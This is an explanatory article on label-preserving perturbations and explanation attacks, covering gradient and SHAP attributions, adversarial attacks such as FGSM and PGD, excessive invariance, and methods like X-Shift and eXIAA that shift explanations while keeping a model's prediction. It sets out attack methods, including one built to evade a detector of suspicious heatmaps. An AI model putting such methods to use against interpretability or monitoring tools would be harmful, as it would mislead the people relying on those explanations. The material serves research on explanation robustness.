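# Label-Preserving Perturbations as a Test of Whether AI Models Share Reasoning

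## What does it mean to keep a model's answer but change its reasons?

A label-preserving perturbation is a change to a model's input that leaves the model's own prediction the same. The prediction is the model's output, such as the class an image classifier scores highest or the final answer a language model gives to a question. Researchers look for these perturbations because a prediction carries little information about what produced it. For example, a classifier can label two photographs "dog" for different reasons, and two models can agree about every photograph while relying on different parts of the images.

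*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a real classifier that reliably sorted reviews as positive or negative. Eshuijs and colleagues examined its internals and found that it relied on correlations between actors' names and sentiment. Some of its attention heads (components that move information between words) used the name to influence the verdict before the model had processed the whole review. Nobody could have detected this from the verdicts alone, at least until the classifier was given a negative review of a film with a well-liked actor.

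The basic experiment is therefore to change the input slightly, check that the prediction stays the same, and see whether the model's reasons have changed. The last step requires some way of identifying those reasons.

### What can stand in for a model's reasons

"Rationale" is a loose word for whatever people take to show why a model made its prediction. It covers several quite different objects.

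The most common kind of explanation is the attribution map, which gives each part of the input a score meant to show how much it contributed. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how fast the model's score for its predicted class changes as each input value changes. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) takes the size of each gradient entry and divides it by the total, so that only relative importance counts. SHAP, a popular alternative, adds a feature to every possible subset of the other features and averages the difference it makes. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), warns that such maps indicate which inputs matter but not how the model uses them, and that different methods can produce substantially different maps for the same prediction.

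Some text classifiers select words from the input as a rationale for their prediction. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes their two-part design. A rationalizer reads the text and marks each word or sentence with a one or a zero, and a predictor then receives only the parts marked with a one. This offers a stronger guarantee than an attribution map because unselected words cannot reach the predictor directly. However, it does not explain why the rationalizer chose those words, and the unselected words may have influenced that choice, since the rationalizer read the whole text.

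Language models can also write out their reasons. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes chains of thought as streams of synthetic text that a model produces before answering. They are appealing largely because anyone can read them without special tools. But the text is also an output of the model, and nothing guarantees that the written steps caused the answer.

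The remaining options look inside the network. Activations are the values of its units as it processes an input, and their pattern at one layer is the input's representation. Researchers often read representations with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation, whose nodes are components or learned features and whose edges are the flow of information between them. Some circuits account for a capability across a whole dataset, while others trace the computation on one particular input. Only the second kind is much use for comparing two inputs, because a single circuit fitted to a dataset cannot show that the model processed two of its inputs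 differently.

An explanation's faithfulness is how well it reflects the process that produced the prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing a person finds the explanation. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

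### Whose label stays the same?

Papers use "label-preserving" for two different conditions. Ghorbani and colleagues preserve the *predicted* label, meaning the network must give the perturbed image the same class as before. Much of the literature on language instead preserves the *true* label. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced a testing method called CheckList, applies label-preserving perturbations such as typos or a changed place name and then tests whether the prediction stays the same. Here the label must be the true one, because if the perturbations were chosen to preserve the prediction, the test could never fail.

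*It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026) explains this second usage for questions about images. A crop or brightness change qualifies if the true answer is still correct afterwards, "by construction, not by assumption about the model". *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) and *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) share this usage.

A perturbation can preserve an input's true label without preserving the model's prediction, and vice versa. In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021), "label preservation" means that a human reader still finds the original sentiment in a sentence while the model's prediction flips, which makes the sentence an adversarial example. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, construct small changes that alter what an image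 actually shows without changing the model's prediction.

Confusing an input's true label with the model's answer can distort a measurement of explanation stability. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores this stability by averaging the cosine similarity of SHAP values across pairs of inputs with the same label. It uses the true label where the dataset supplies one and the model's predicted label otherwise. Two reviews with the same true label can therefore be paired even if the model got only one of them right. Their SHAP values should differ, because the model gave them different answers. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem when it perturbs questions for language models. It requires the model's answer to stay correct and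 uses a second language model to judge whether the question still means the same thing.

We can call a perturbation label-preserving if it leaves the model's prediction the same, and meaning-preserving if it leaves the correct answer the same, whatever the model then predicts. To study a model's reasons, it is natural to hold its prediction fixed. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use correct labels at all, since we should be able to interpret a model's mistakes just as well as its successes.

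### A model with two inputs

A very small model can show the effect. Model A takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes the score max(x₁, x₂), the larger of the two. It answers "yes" when the score is at least 0.5.

At the input (0.8, 0.7), the score is 0.8 and the answer is "yes". A small change in x₁ changes the score by the same amount, while a small change in x₂ has no effect, so the gradient is (1, 0) and x₁ gets all the credit. At (0.74, 0.76), neither number has changed by more than 0.06, the score is 0.76, and the answer is still "yes". But x₂ is now the larger number, so the gradient is (0, 1) and all the credit moves to x₂, which is the largest change possible in an attribution map over two inputs.

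A much smaller step, from (0.751, 0.750) to (0.750, 0.751), also flips the gradient completely, and it leaves the score unchanged. The gradient flips between any two points on opposite sides of the line x₁ = x₂. Large networks have a great many such lines. Networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and turn negative ones into zero, compute functions made of flat pieces joined at creases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits Dombrowski and colleagues with the intuition that, because the prediction is piecewise linear but a gradient attribution is piecewise constant, a small step across a crease makes the attribution jump while the prediction barely moves.

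A different attribution method can give a different result for the same two points. The averaging rule behind SHAP, with absent inputs set to zero, is one example. At (0.8, 0.7), x₁ adds 0.8 on its own and 0.1 when x₂ is already present, for an average of 0.45. The same calculation for x₂ gives 0.35. At (0.74, 0.76), the scores are 0.37 for x₁ and 0.39 for x₂. The cosine similarity between the two SHAP maps is about 0.99, whereas between the two gradient maps it is zero, even though both methods are applied to the same Model A.

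### The search problem

Finding such pairs on purpose is an optimisation problem. Ghorbani and colleagues stated it for attribution maps and for scores over training examples, and the same form fits any rationale. Given an input x, find the input x′ that solves:

> maximise D(R(x), R(x′)) subject to f(x′) = f(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

R(x) is the rationale for x, of whatever kind. When R is an explanation method, the search is an explanation attack.

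D measures how far apart two rationales are, and the choice of D can determine whether they count as different. Ghorbani and colleagues use the correlation between two rankings of the features, or count how many of the top k features stay in the top k. For Model A, the SHAP maps are nearly identical by cosine similarity, but they disagree completely if D compares only the top-ranked input, because x₂ overtakes x₁.

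The condition f(x′) = f(x) requires the prediction to stay the same. In *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), this means that the top class stays the same, however much the model's confidence changes. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) also requires the score behind the prediction to stay within a set tolerance. A tolerance of 0.01 would rule out the first pair of points for Model A, whose scores are 0.80 and 0.76, but allow the second pair. Zhang and colleagues use a penalty instead of a strict condition. They look for a short run of words that, when inserted into every text in a dataset, maximises the average change in the selected words minus a penalty for changes in the prediction. Some predictions can still flip, so they measure the damage to the rationale only on texts whose prediction stayed the same.

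Finally, ε caps the size of the change. For images, it usually limits how much any pixel may change or how much the image may change overall. For text, it might limit the number of inserted or replaced words. Without a cap, two unrelated photographs of dogs would trivially solve the problem, since nobody expects their attribution maps to match. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so researchers also rely on a small ε to preserve the input's meaning. This usually works, but the images that Tramèr and colleagues built show that a small change can still alter the meaning.

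### From equal answers to equal reasoning

Even if the search succeeds, we need a premise that connects predictions to reasoning before we can conclude anything from it. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed how researchers in natural language processing had tested faithfulness and identified the premises those tests rely on. Two of these premises matter here.

Under the *Model Assumption*, two models reason in the same way if and only if their predictions match. Under the *Prediction Assumption*, a model given similar inputs "makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar". An explanation method is therefore unfaithful under the first assumption if it explains two models differently when they make the same decisions, and under the second if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg were describing what others took for granted, and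 they left whether the assumptions are valid to later work.

The "if and only if" in each assumption contains two claims. The first is that the same reasoning leads to the same answers. Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?*, rely on this claim when they paraphrase a chain of thought and check that the model still reaches the same answer. The second is that the same answers imply the same reasoning. Explanation attacks depend on this second claim. If answering two similar inputs alike means that the model reasoned alike on both, then a method that explains them differently is unfaithful.

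Model A casts doubt on that inference. The points (0.8, 0.7) and (0.74, 0.76) are close together and get the same answer, so by the corollary the gradient is an unfaithful explanation. Yet the gradient accurately describes how the score responds to small changes. At (0.74, 0.76), lowering x₁ a little leaves the score unchanged, while lowering x₂ reduces it. One can keep the Prediction Assumption and reject the gradient, or keep the gradient and say that the model's grounds shifted from x₁ to x₂. The right choice depends on what "reasoning" means. Model A takes the larger number both times, so its reasoning is the same if the word means the rule, but different if it means the input that fixed the score. The assumption doesn't specify which meaning applies, so it can't settle the matter by itself.

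A model's answer can also change while its reasons stay the same. Model A applies the same rule at (0.51, 0.2) and (0.49, 0.2), and x₁ determines the score both times, but it answers "yes" at the first point and "no" at the second.

As for the Model Assumption, suppose a program answers "yes" if x₁ is at least 0.5 and reads x₂ only if it is not. The program agrees with Model A on every input. Yet at (0.74, 0.76) it never reads x₂, while Model A's gradient gives x₂ all the credit. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) works out a larger case, addition that wraps around at a number p, as hours do on a clock. A lookup table and a single shared rule can give identical predictions with identical confidence, but editing one table entry leaves the others unchanged, while any edit to the rule affects many sums at once. For p = 5, the table allows 100 independent changes to the predictions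 and the rule allows 4. It seems hard to call these the same reasoning process.

The Prediction Assumption also fails outside toy models. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out that an equal prediction is a weak constraint, because a model that reasoned at random between two classes would repeat its answer half the time. They trained a sentiment classifier that selects words from a sentence and predicts from those alone, then searched for near-synonymous rewrites that kept its prediction. With 10% of the words changed, 31.8% of sentences had a rewrite whose selected words shared nothing with the original selection, even counting synonyms as matches. With 20% changed, the figure was 50.5%. In those cases, the part of the model that made the decision gave the same answer for both sentences using no shared evidence.

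## How does this differ from an adversarial attack?

An adversarial attack is a search for a small change to an input that makes the model's prediction wrong. One of the simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014):

> x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, which grows as the model, with parameters θ, does worse at giving x its correct label y. The gradient of J shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. FGSM ignores the gradient's size and moves all the pixels at once, each by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

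Each pixel barely changes, but an image has many pixels. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the step shifts the score by εmn, which grows with n even if ε stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1. A simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, and a neural network got 89.4% wrong.

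An attacker who wants a particular wrong label can instead step in the direction that lowers the loss for that label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) calls this a targeted attack. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a refinement that takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and keeping the total change within ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD), now a standard attack, works in much the same way.

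An explanation attack can use the same gradients and the same limit on the size of the change, but it has a different objective:

> Adversarial attack: maximise J(θ, x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε
>
> Explanation attack: maximise D(R(x), R(x′)) subject to f(x′) = f(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

An adversarial attack is meant to push an input across the decision boundary, the surface where the model's prediction changes, while an explanation attack must keep the input on the same side. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls the set of all inputs with the same predicted class as an input x a pre-image. An explanation attack searches this set for an input with a different rationale.

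### How far each attack has to go

Model A, for example, answers "yes" when the larger of its two inputs is at least 0.5. Starting from (0.8, 0.7), the gradient's credit moves from x₁ to x₂ at the line x₁ = x₂. The nearest point on that line is (0.75, 0.75), at a distance of √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.07. The answer changes only when both inputs fall below 0.5. The nearest such point is just past (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of √(0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.36, about five times as far.

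If the attacker can move the input by at most 0.2, no adversarial example exists, but the gradient map can still flip completely.

FGSM fails on Model A for any ε. At (0.8, 0.7), small changes in x₂ don't affect the score, so the single step lowers x₁ and leaves x₂ at 0.7, which is enough for a "yes" by itself. An attack with many small steps succeeds if ε is large enough. It lowers x₁ until x₂ is the larger number, then lowers x₂, and continues this way until both are below 0.5. The gradient map switches from x₁ to x₂ well before the answer changes, even though the attack isn't designed to change the explanation.

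### Why robust predictions can have unstable explanations

The usual defence against adversarial attacks is adversarial training. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an inner step that searches for the perturbation within a permitted distance ε that most increases the loss, and an outer step that adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that worst-case loss. The standard loss depends only on the model's outputs, so a model can do well on it even if its gradient changes direction several times within ε.

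A prediction is robust if the input is far from the decision boundary, whereas a gradient map is stable if the gradient changes slowly, which depends on the function's curvature. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, show that training with a larger learning rate can reduce this curvature and stabilise gradient maps. But this often doesn't stabilise maps built from attention weights, which set how much each part of the input draws on the others.

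*Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) measured both accuracy under attack and the stability of explanations on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. An ordinary network classified 90.86% of clean images correctly but only 0.01% under adversarial attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 73.01%. Yet the overlap between the most important pixels before and after an attack on the explanation rose only from 39.01% to 46.12%. A training method that also targeted stable explanations reached an overlap of 81.50% with almost the same accuracy under attack (71.61%).

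Adversarial training helped more on a traffic-sign dataset, where it raised the overlap from 54.16% to 68.85%. *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (2024) also cites studies in which models that resisted explanation attacks tended to resist ordinary ones. The two kinds of robustness may well be linked, but the Fashion-MNIST result shows that we can't infer a stable explanation from a robust prediction.

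A test of an explanation method can also mislead if the perturbation changes the classifier's prediction, because a different attribution map then doesn't show that the method is unstable. In *Rethinking Robustness*, a classifier mislabelled images about half the time with random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% of the time with noise of up to 0.06.

A stable explanation isn't necessarily reassuring. Chen and colleagues point out that an attribution map can barely change under attack and still highlight a misleading region the whole time.

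### The possible cases

*When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) classifies attacks by whether the model's prediction is correct and whether its explanation agrees with the one a human would give. The table below adapts this idea to compare an original input with its perturbed version.

| Prediction | Rationale | True meaning | Case |
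|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | Harmless change |
| Same | Changed | Same | Explanation attack |
| Changed | Changed | Same | Adversarial example whose explanation also changes |
| Changed | Same | Same | Mirror case: adversarial example with the original explanation |
| Same | Same | Changed | Excessive invariance |
| Same | Changed | Changed | Excessive invariance, but with a change in the rationale |
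| Changed | Changed | Changed | Normal response to a different input |
| Changed | Same | Changed | New answer to a different input, with the old explanation |

The same pair of inputs can belong in different rows, depending on which rationale we use. For Model A, moving from (0.8, 0.7) to (0.74, 0.76) is an explanation attack if we use the gradient, but close to a harmless change if we compare SHAP values by cosine similarity.

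An attack on a model's explanation can do damage even when the model's answer is right. Vadillo and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly rejects a loan application but gives the wrong explanation, so the applicant doesn't learn what to fix. If an attack changes both the prediction and the explanation, the new explanation may fit the wrong answer and make it more convincing.

### Changing the answer but keeping the explanation

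Baia, Poggioni and Cavallaro (2023), in *Black-box Attacks on Image Activity Prediction and Its Natural Language Explanations*, tried to change a model's prediction while preserving its explanation, and vice versa. The model, NLX-GPT, names the activity in a photograph and writes a sentence justifying its choice. They took 1,829 photographs whose activity the model had named correctly and, using only its outputs, searched for recoloured or filtered versions that would have either effect.

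To compare explanations, they used a language model to score the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 1. Two sentences about someone standing on a bridge with a backpack scored 0.97, while one of them scored 0.69 against a sentence about someone in a field with a frisbee. After asking eleven people to rate pairs of explanations, they counted a score below 0.85 as a change in explanation.

Depending on the search method, Baia and colleagues kept the activity and changed the explanation for 49% to 78% of the photographs. They changed the activity and kept the explanation for 43% to 65%. Some of the cases in this second group probably took little effort. When they used one of their filters to attack only the activity, about 66% of the photographs with a new activity also got a different explanation, so roughly a third kept a similar one without the attack trying to preserve it.

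They assume that a faithful explanation must change when the prediction does. That seems too strong, because someone on a bridge with a backpack could be hiking or sightseeing, and the same sentence could support either answer. A model could also have two good reasons for one answer and write down only one each time. The experiment shows that it is easy to change the sentence or the answer without changing the other, but it doesn't show how often the sentence misdescribes the model's reasons. The attacks also had no strict limit on the size of the colour changes, so the success rates may not apply to small perturbations.

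Heatmaps have the same weakness. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) introduced ADV², an attack that fools an image classifier and its explanation method together. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) breaks it into two steps. The attacker first changes the prediction, then looks for further changes that restore the original heatmap while keeping the new label. The second step is a label-preserving search, but it starts from an adversarial example and aims for a particular heatmap. Restoring the original heatmap lets the attack evade a detector that looks for suspicious ones.

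### Excessive invariance

A model can also keep its prediction when the correct answer has changed. Jacobsen and colleagues showed this with an image classifier that can run backwards. The network converts an image into 1,000 class scores and a second set of numbers that has no effect on the prediction. They combined the scores from one photograph with the second set of numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. Each new image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same class scores as the first.

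The classifier was nearly as accurate as a standard network called VGG19, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 28.7% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A gradient search produced the same failure in ResNet-152, which can't be run backwards. Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame the standard training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to get the label right but not for using all the relevant evidence.

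The same misclassified image can be an adversarial example or a case of excessive invariance, depending on which image was altered to produce it. Suppose a model labels a picture of a cat "dog". If we made the picture by altering another cat picture that the model labelled correctly, it is an adversarial example, because the prediction changed although the meaning didn't. If we made it by altering a picture of a dog, it is a case of excessive invariance, because the model still predicts "dog" after the animal has changed.

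Defending against adversarial examples can make excessive invariance worse. Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits and asked 40 people to label them. They tested a classifier mathematically guaranteed to correctly label at least 87% of the test digits after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The proof was correct, but it assumed that the original labels still applied after such changes. On 100 automatically altered digits within this limit, the classifier's predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but the human labels only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

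In their main comparison, every defended model did worse than an undefended one on digits whose meaning had changed. When the change affected only a few pixels, the undefended model agreed with people on 80% of these digits, while a model built to resist that kind of change agreed on 38%. Jacobsen (2019) reports the same pattern in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*.

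This matters for explanation attacks because the more robust a model is, the more an attacker can change an input without changing the prediction. Some of the changed inputs may no longer mean the same thing as the original. If the rationale changes for those inputs, it may reflect a real difference that the prediction does not.

### X-Shift: an explanation attack on CLIP

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) compares an explanation attack called X-Shift with the adversarial attacks FGSM and PGD. X-Shift targets CLIP, a family of models that represent images and text as vectors in the same space. CLIP labels an image by finding the text whose vector best matches the vector for the whole image. It also produces a vector for each patch, and the similarity between these vectors and the vector for a word such as "bench" gives a heatmap. X-Shift is designed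 to redirect the heatmap towards another concept, such as "ground", while CLIP still labels the image "bench".

The attack minimises a sum of four terms:

> L = L_xai + λ_pred L_pred + λ_patch L_patch + λ_ent L_entropy

The first term makes a chosen number of patches more similar to the target word and the rest less similar. The second penalises changes to the whole-image vector that would weaken the original prediction. The third pushes each patch to match the target word better than any other label. The fourth favours a concentrated heatmap. X-Shift also limits how many pixels can change.

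Babadi and Karimipour tested three versions of CLIP on images from ImageNet, MS-COCO and Flickr30k. They measured heatmap overlap by dividing the number of patches in both top-ranked sets by the number in either set. The average overlap was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56 to 0.61 on MS-COCO and 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k. An overlap of 0.45 means about 62% of the top patches stayed in the top set, while 0.87 means about 93% did. So the heatmaps changed substantially on ImageNet but fairly little on Flickr30k.

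Perturbations made for one version of CLIP transferred only partly to another, with the overlap ranging from 0.59 to 0.86. Heatmaps from three other explanation methods also changed under the attack, but the paper acknowledges that these methods give poor maps for CLIP even on clean images.

The comparison with FGSM and PGD used one pair of concepts per CLIP version, "airplane" to "ground" on the larger model and "cat" to "ground" on a smaller one. In the table, similarity is the cosine similarity between the whole-image vectors before and after the attack.

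| Attack | Pixel limit | Heatmap overlap (airplane / cat) | Similarity (airplane / cat) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, targeted | 128/255 | 0.18 / 0.38 | 0.47 / 0.43 | Changed |
| FGSM, untargeted | 128/255 | 0.20 / 0.06 | 0.44 / 0.43 | Changed |
| PGD, targeted | 128/255 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.19 / 0.12 | Changed |
| PGD, untargeted | 128/255 | 0.18 / 0.06 | 0.29 / 0.49 | Changed |
| X-Shift | 4/255 | 0.23 / 0.50 | 0.87 / 0.95 | Same |

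FGSM and PGD moved the heatmap more than X-Shift did. They did not preserve the prediction, which is unsurprising because they are designed to change it and could alter the image by up to half the full brightness range. X-Shift preserved the prediction by design, and its limit was 32 times smaller. The results show that the heatmap can be moved without changing the answer, but not how the three methods would compare under the same limit.

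It is also unclear how much each part of X-Shift contributes. When Babadi and Karimipour removed the term meant to move the heatmap, the overlap was 0.72, compared with 0.79 for the full attack. Lower overlap means a larger shift, so the heatmap moved more without that term, although they describe that movement as minimal.

The X-Shift paper interprets the high similarity and small probability changes as "indicating negligible impact on the model's decision process". If that is right, the heatmap changed while CLIP's reasoning stayed much the same. X-Shift would then be evidence that CLIP's heatmaps are unreliable, not that CLIP reached the same answer for different reasons.

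But their measurements don't establish this. In the comparison with FGSM and PGD, X-Shift changed the probability by at most 0.0003, but FGSM changed the answer with shifts of only 0.0014 to 0.0016. On ImageNet, X-Shift's effect was larger for two of the three models: the probability change was 0.004, and the similarity of the whole-image vectors was only about 0.81. Even identical whole-image vectors wouldn't settle whether CLIP's reasoning changed, because the vector is the result of the computation and, as with Model A's score, different evidence can produce the same result. Finding out would require examining how CLIP gets from the patches to the whole-image vector.

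## How are such perturbations found?

A search for a changed rationale needs a rule for choosing the next input to try and a rule for keeping the prediction the same. The loosest rule for the prediction keeps only the top label the same, and a stricter one keeps the probability of every class the same. The strictest keeps the representation at some layer unchanged, so everything the model computes from that layer onwards, including the prediction, is also unchanged.

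Researchers can follow a gradient to perturb an image, because pixels can change by tiny amounts, but words can't, so for text they have to try out replacements. A third approach is to move through inputs that give the same output, without considering the explanation.

### Following gradients on images

Ghorbani and colleagues introduced explanation attacks in 2017. They started with a photograph and chose a measure of how far its attribution map had changed. They calculated how each pixel affected that measure, then moved every pixel a small step in the direction that increased it. They repeated this 300 times, keeping each pixel within ε of its original value. Among the resulting images that kept the original top label, they picked the one whose map had changed the most.

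They tried several measures of change, including the loss of importance among the k pixels that originally ranked highest and the distance the map's centre of mass moved. They could also reward importance inside a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, this moved the map's focus to a cloud above the truck.

ReLU networks pose a problem for this search. Their gradient maps are piecewise constant, so the derivative of the map is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore searched on a copy of the network that used a smooth approximation to ReLU:

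> softplus_β(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

The larger β is, the closer softplus comes to ReLU. The images found this way also worked on the original network.

The main experiment used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact network from 2016, classified correctly. Ghorbani and colleagues attacked plain gradients and two methods that compare the input with a reference, such as an average image. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the input and the reference. DeepLIFT traces differences in activation back through the layers. All three kinds of map changed a great deal while the label stayed the same and the confidence hardly moved, though integrated gradients was the hardest to attack.

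Random noise also changed the maps a lot. Moving each pixel up or down by 8, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000. However, the maps kept their overall shape, so this count overstates the change a person would notice. The search that moved the centre of mass produced the most visible changes.

The same approach works on explanations based on training examples. Influence functions estimate which training images most affected the model's loss on a test image. Ghorbani and colleagues used a single-step attack, like FGSM, against them on 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers. On average, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. For one sunflower picture, the top examples changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, even though the model became more confident that the picture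 showed a sunflower.

None of these measures of change includes the prediction, but a search can still change the map a lot without affecting the score much. On 1,000 small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the direction that changed the map fastest was often nearly perpendicular to the direction that changed the score fastest, which explains how the label could survive. Two random directions in a space of 3,072 pixel values are also nearly perpendicular, so this result is weaker evidence about how the map and the score are related than it sounds.

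To explain the fragility itself, Ghorbani and colleagues looked at second derivatives. A small step δ changes the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. H is zero in a linear model, so its gradient never changes. Their simplest vulnerable model is S = g(w·x), a weighted sum followed by a curved function g. A step changes each feature's score by the proportion:

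> (w·δ) · g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

With many inputs, tiny changes to each can add up to a large value of w·δ. But the formula gives the same proportional change for every feature, so the map doesn't change once the scores are divided by their total, as they were in the experiments. Relative importance can shift only if the gradient changes direction, as it does in Model A, where the score is the larger of two inputs.

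Ghorbani and colleagues attributed the difference between the gradient maps of the original and altered images to the network, not to a flaw in the maps. The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both images.

### Choosing the new map in advance

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose what the new map will look like. They minimised a loss with two terms:

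> L = ‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

The first term pulls h(x′), the map for the altered image, towards a target map hᵗ. The second keeps g, the full set of class probabilities, close to its original value, and γ sets the balance between the two terms. The loss has no term for the size of the perturbation, but the perturbations were still hard to see.

The target map came from a second photograph. For example, the researchers altered a picture of a dog until its explanation map matched the one for a picture of a cat. A map taken from another photograph can look ordinary to a user, who might be suspicious of a scrambled one. The researchers tested the method on the VGG-16 network, using 100 images for each of six explanation methods. No image changed class, and the class probabilities typically moved by only about 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

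Dombrowski and colleagues then gave a geometric argument for why this works. All the inputs with the same score form a surface, called a level set. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, just as the steepest path up a hill crosses the contour lines at right angles. An attacker who moves along the surface keeps the score fixed, and the gradient changes direction only if the surface curves.

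In Model A, the inputs with a score of 0.8 form two straight lines that meet at (0.8, 0.8), where the gradient changes direction abruptly.

For networks that use softplus, under some conditions on the gradient and the surface, the change in the map has an upper bound:

> ‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, p₀) ≤ βC · d(p, p₀)

Here h is the gradient rescaled to length one, λ_max is the sharpest curvature nearby, d is the distance between the two points along the surface, and C depends on the network's weights. The bound can be large either because the surface bends sharply or because it is so folded that two nearby inputs are far apart along it. For a ReLU network, β is effectively infinite, so there is no bound.

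An upper bound shows that curvature limits the attack, but it doesn't show that curvature caused any particular attack to succeed. Better evidence comes from the proposed remedy, β-smoothing, which leaves the model unchanged but computes its explanations on a copy that uses softplus with a β of about 1. Lowering β restored the original maps for all six explanation methods, although the proof covers only the gradient. New attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were also less successful.

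β-smoothing resembles an older method called SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for many noisy copies of an image. For a network with one layer and a single output, the two are equivalent in the limit of infinitely many copies. β-smoothing is much cheaper because it needs one pass through the network, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

Model A shows what smoothing can cost. Its score can be written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and replacing ReLU with softplus at β = 1 gives these gradients:

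| Input | Original gradient | Smoothed gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.7) | (1, 0) | (0.525, 0.475) |
| (0.74, 0.76) | (0, 1) | (0.495, 0.505) |

The smoothed map is stable, but it gives x₂ nearly half the credit at (0.8, 0.7), where small changes in x₂ have no effect on the real model. The smoothed copy also computes a different score, about 1.44 instead of 0.8. So a more stable map may be a less accurate description of the model's local behaviour.

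### eXIAA: one step, with no access to the model's internals

Both searches need access to the network's gradients and take hundreds of steps. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attack, eXIAA, that needs only the model's predictions and explanations and takes one step.

Suppose the model labels a photograph "dog" and its second choice is "cat". eXIAA takes a picture that the model confidently labels "cat", uses an attribution map to find that picture's most important features, and faintly blends them into the dog photograph, with a weight α controlling the strength of the blend. On CIFAR-10, using the second-choice class worked at least as well as using any other class.

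Pesce and colleagues tested two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B16. They added up the absolute changes in the map and divided the total by the size of the original map, so the result can exceed 100%. The figures below are for a version of DeepLIFT that approximates SHAP values, with the top 20% of the cat picture's positive features blended in.

| Model | Perturbation | α | Change in map | Change in confidence (percentage points) |
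|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B16 | eXIAA | 0.06 | 129.3% | 3.27 |
| ViT-B16 | Random noise | 0.06 | 68.7% | 0.68 |
| ViT-B16 | Random noise | 0.15 | 105.3% | 1.72 |
| ResNet-18 | eXIAA | 0.06 | 66.9% | 3.18 |
| ResNet-18 | Random noise | 0.06 | 58.1% | 1.30 |
| ResNet-18 | Random noise | 0.12 | 77.0% | 2.91 |

At the same α, eXIAA changed both the maps and the confidence more than noise did. On ResNet-18, stronger noise changed the map more than eXIAA did and changed the confidence slightly less. eXIAA therefore has no clear advantage over noise on that network if the aim is to preserve the prediction.

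eXIAA also has no step that enforces the original label. It relies on a small α, and an average change in confidence doesn't tell us whether every image kept its class. The blended image also contains faint evidence for "cat", so some change in the map may be an accurate response to what is now in the picture.

### Swapping words

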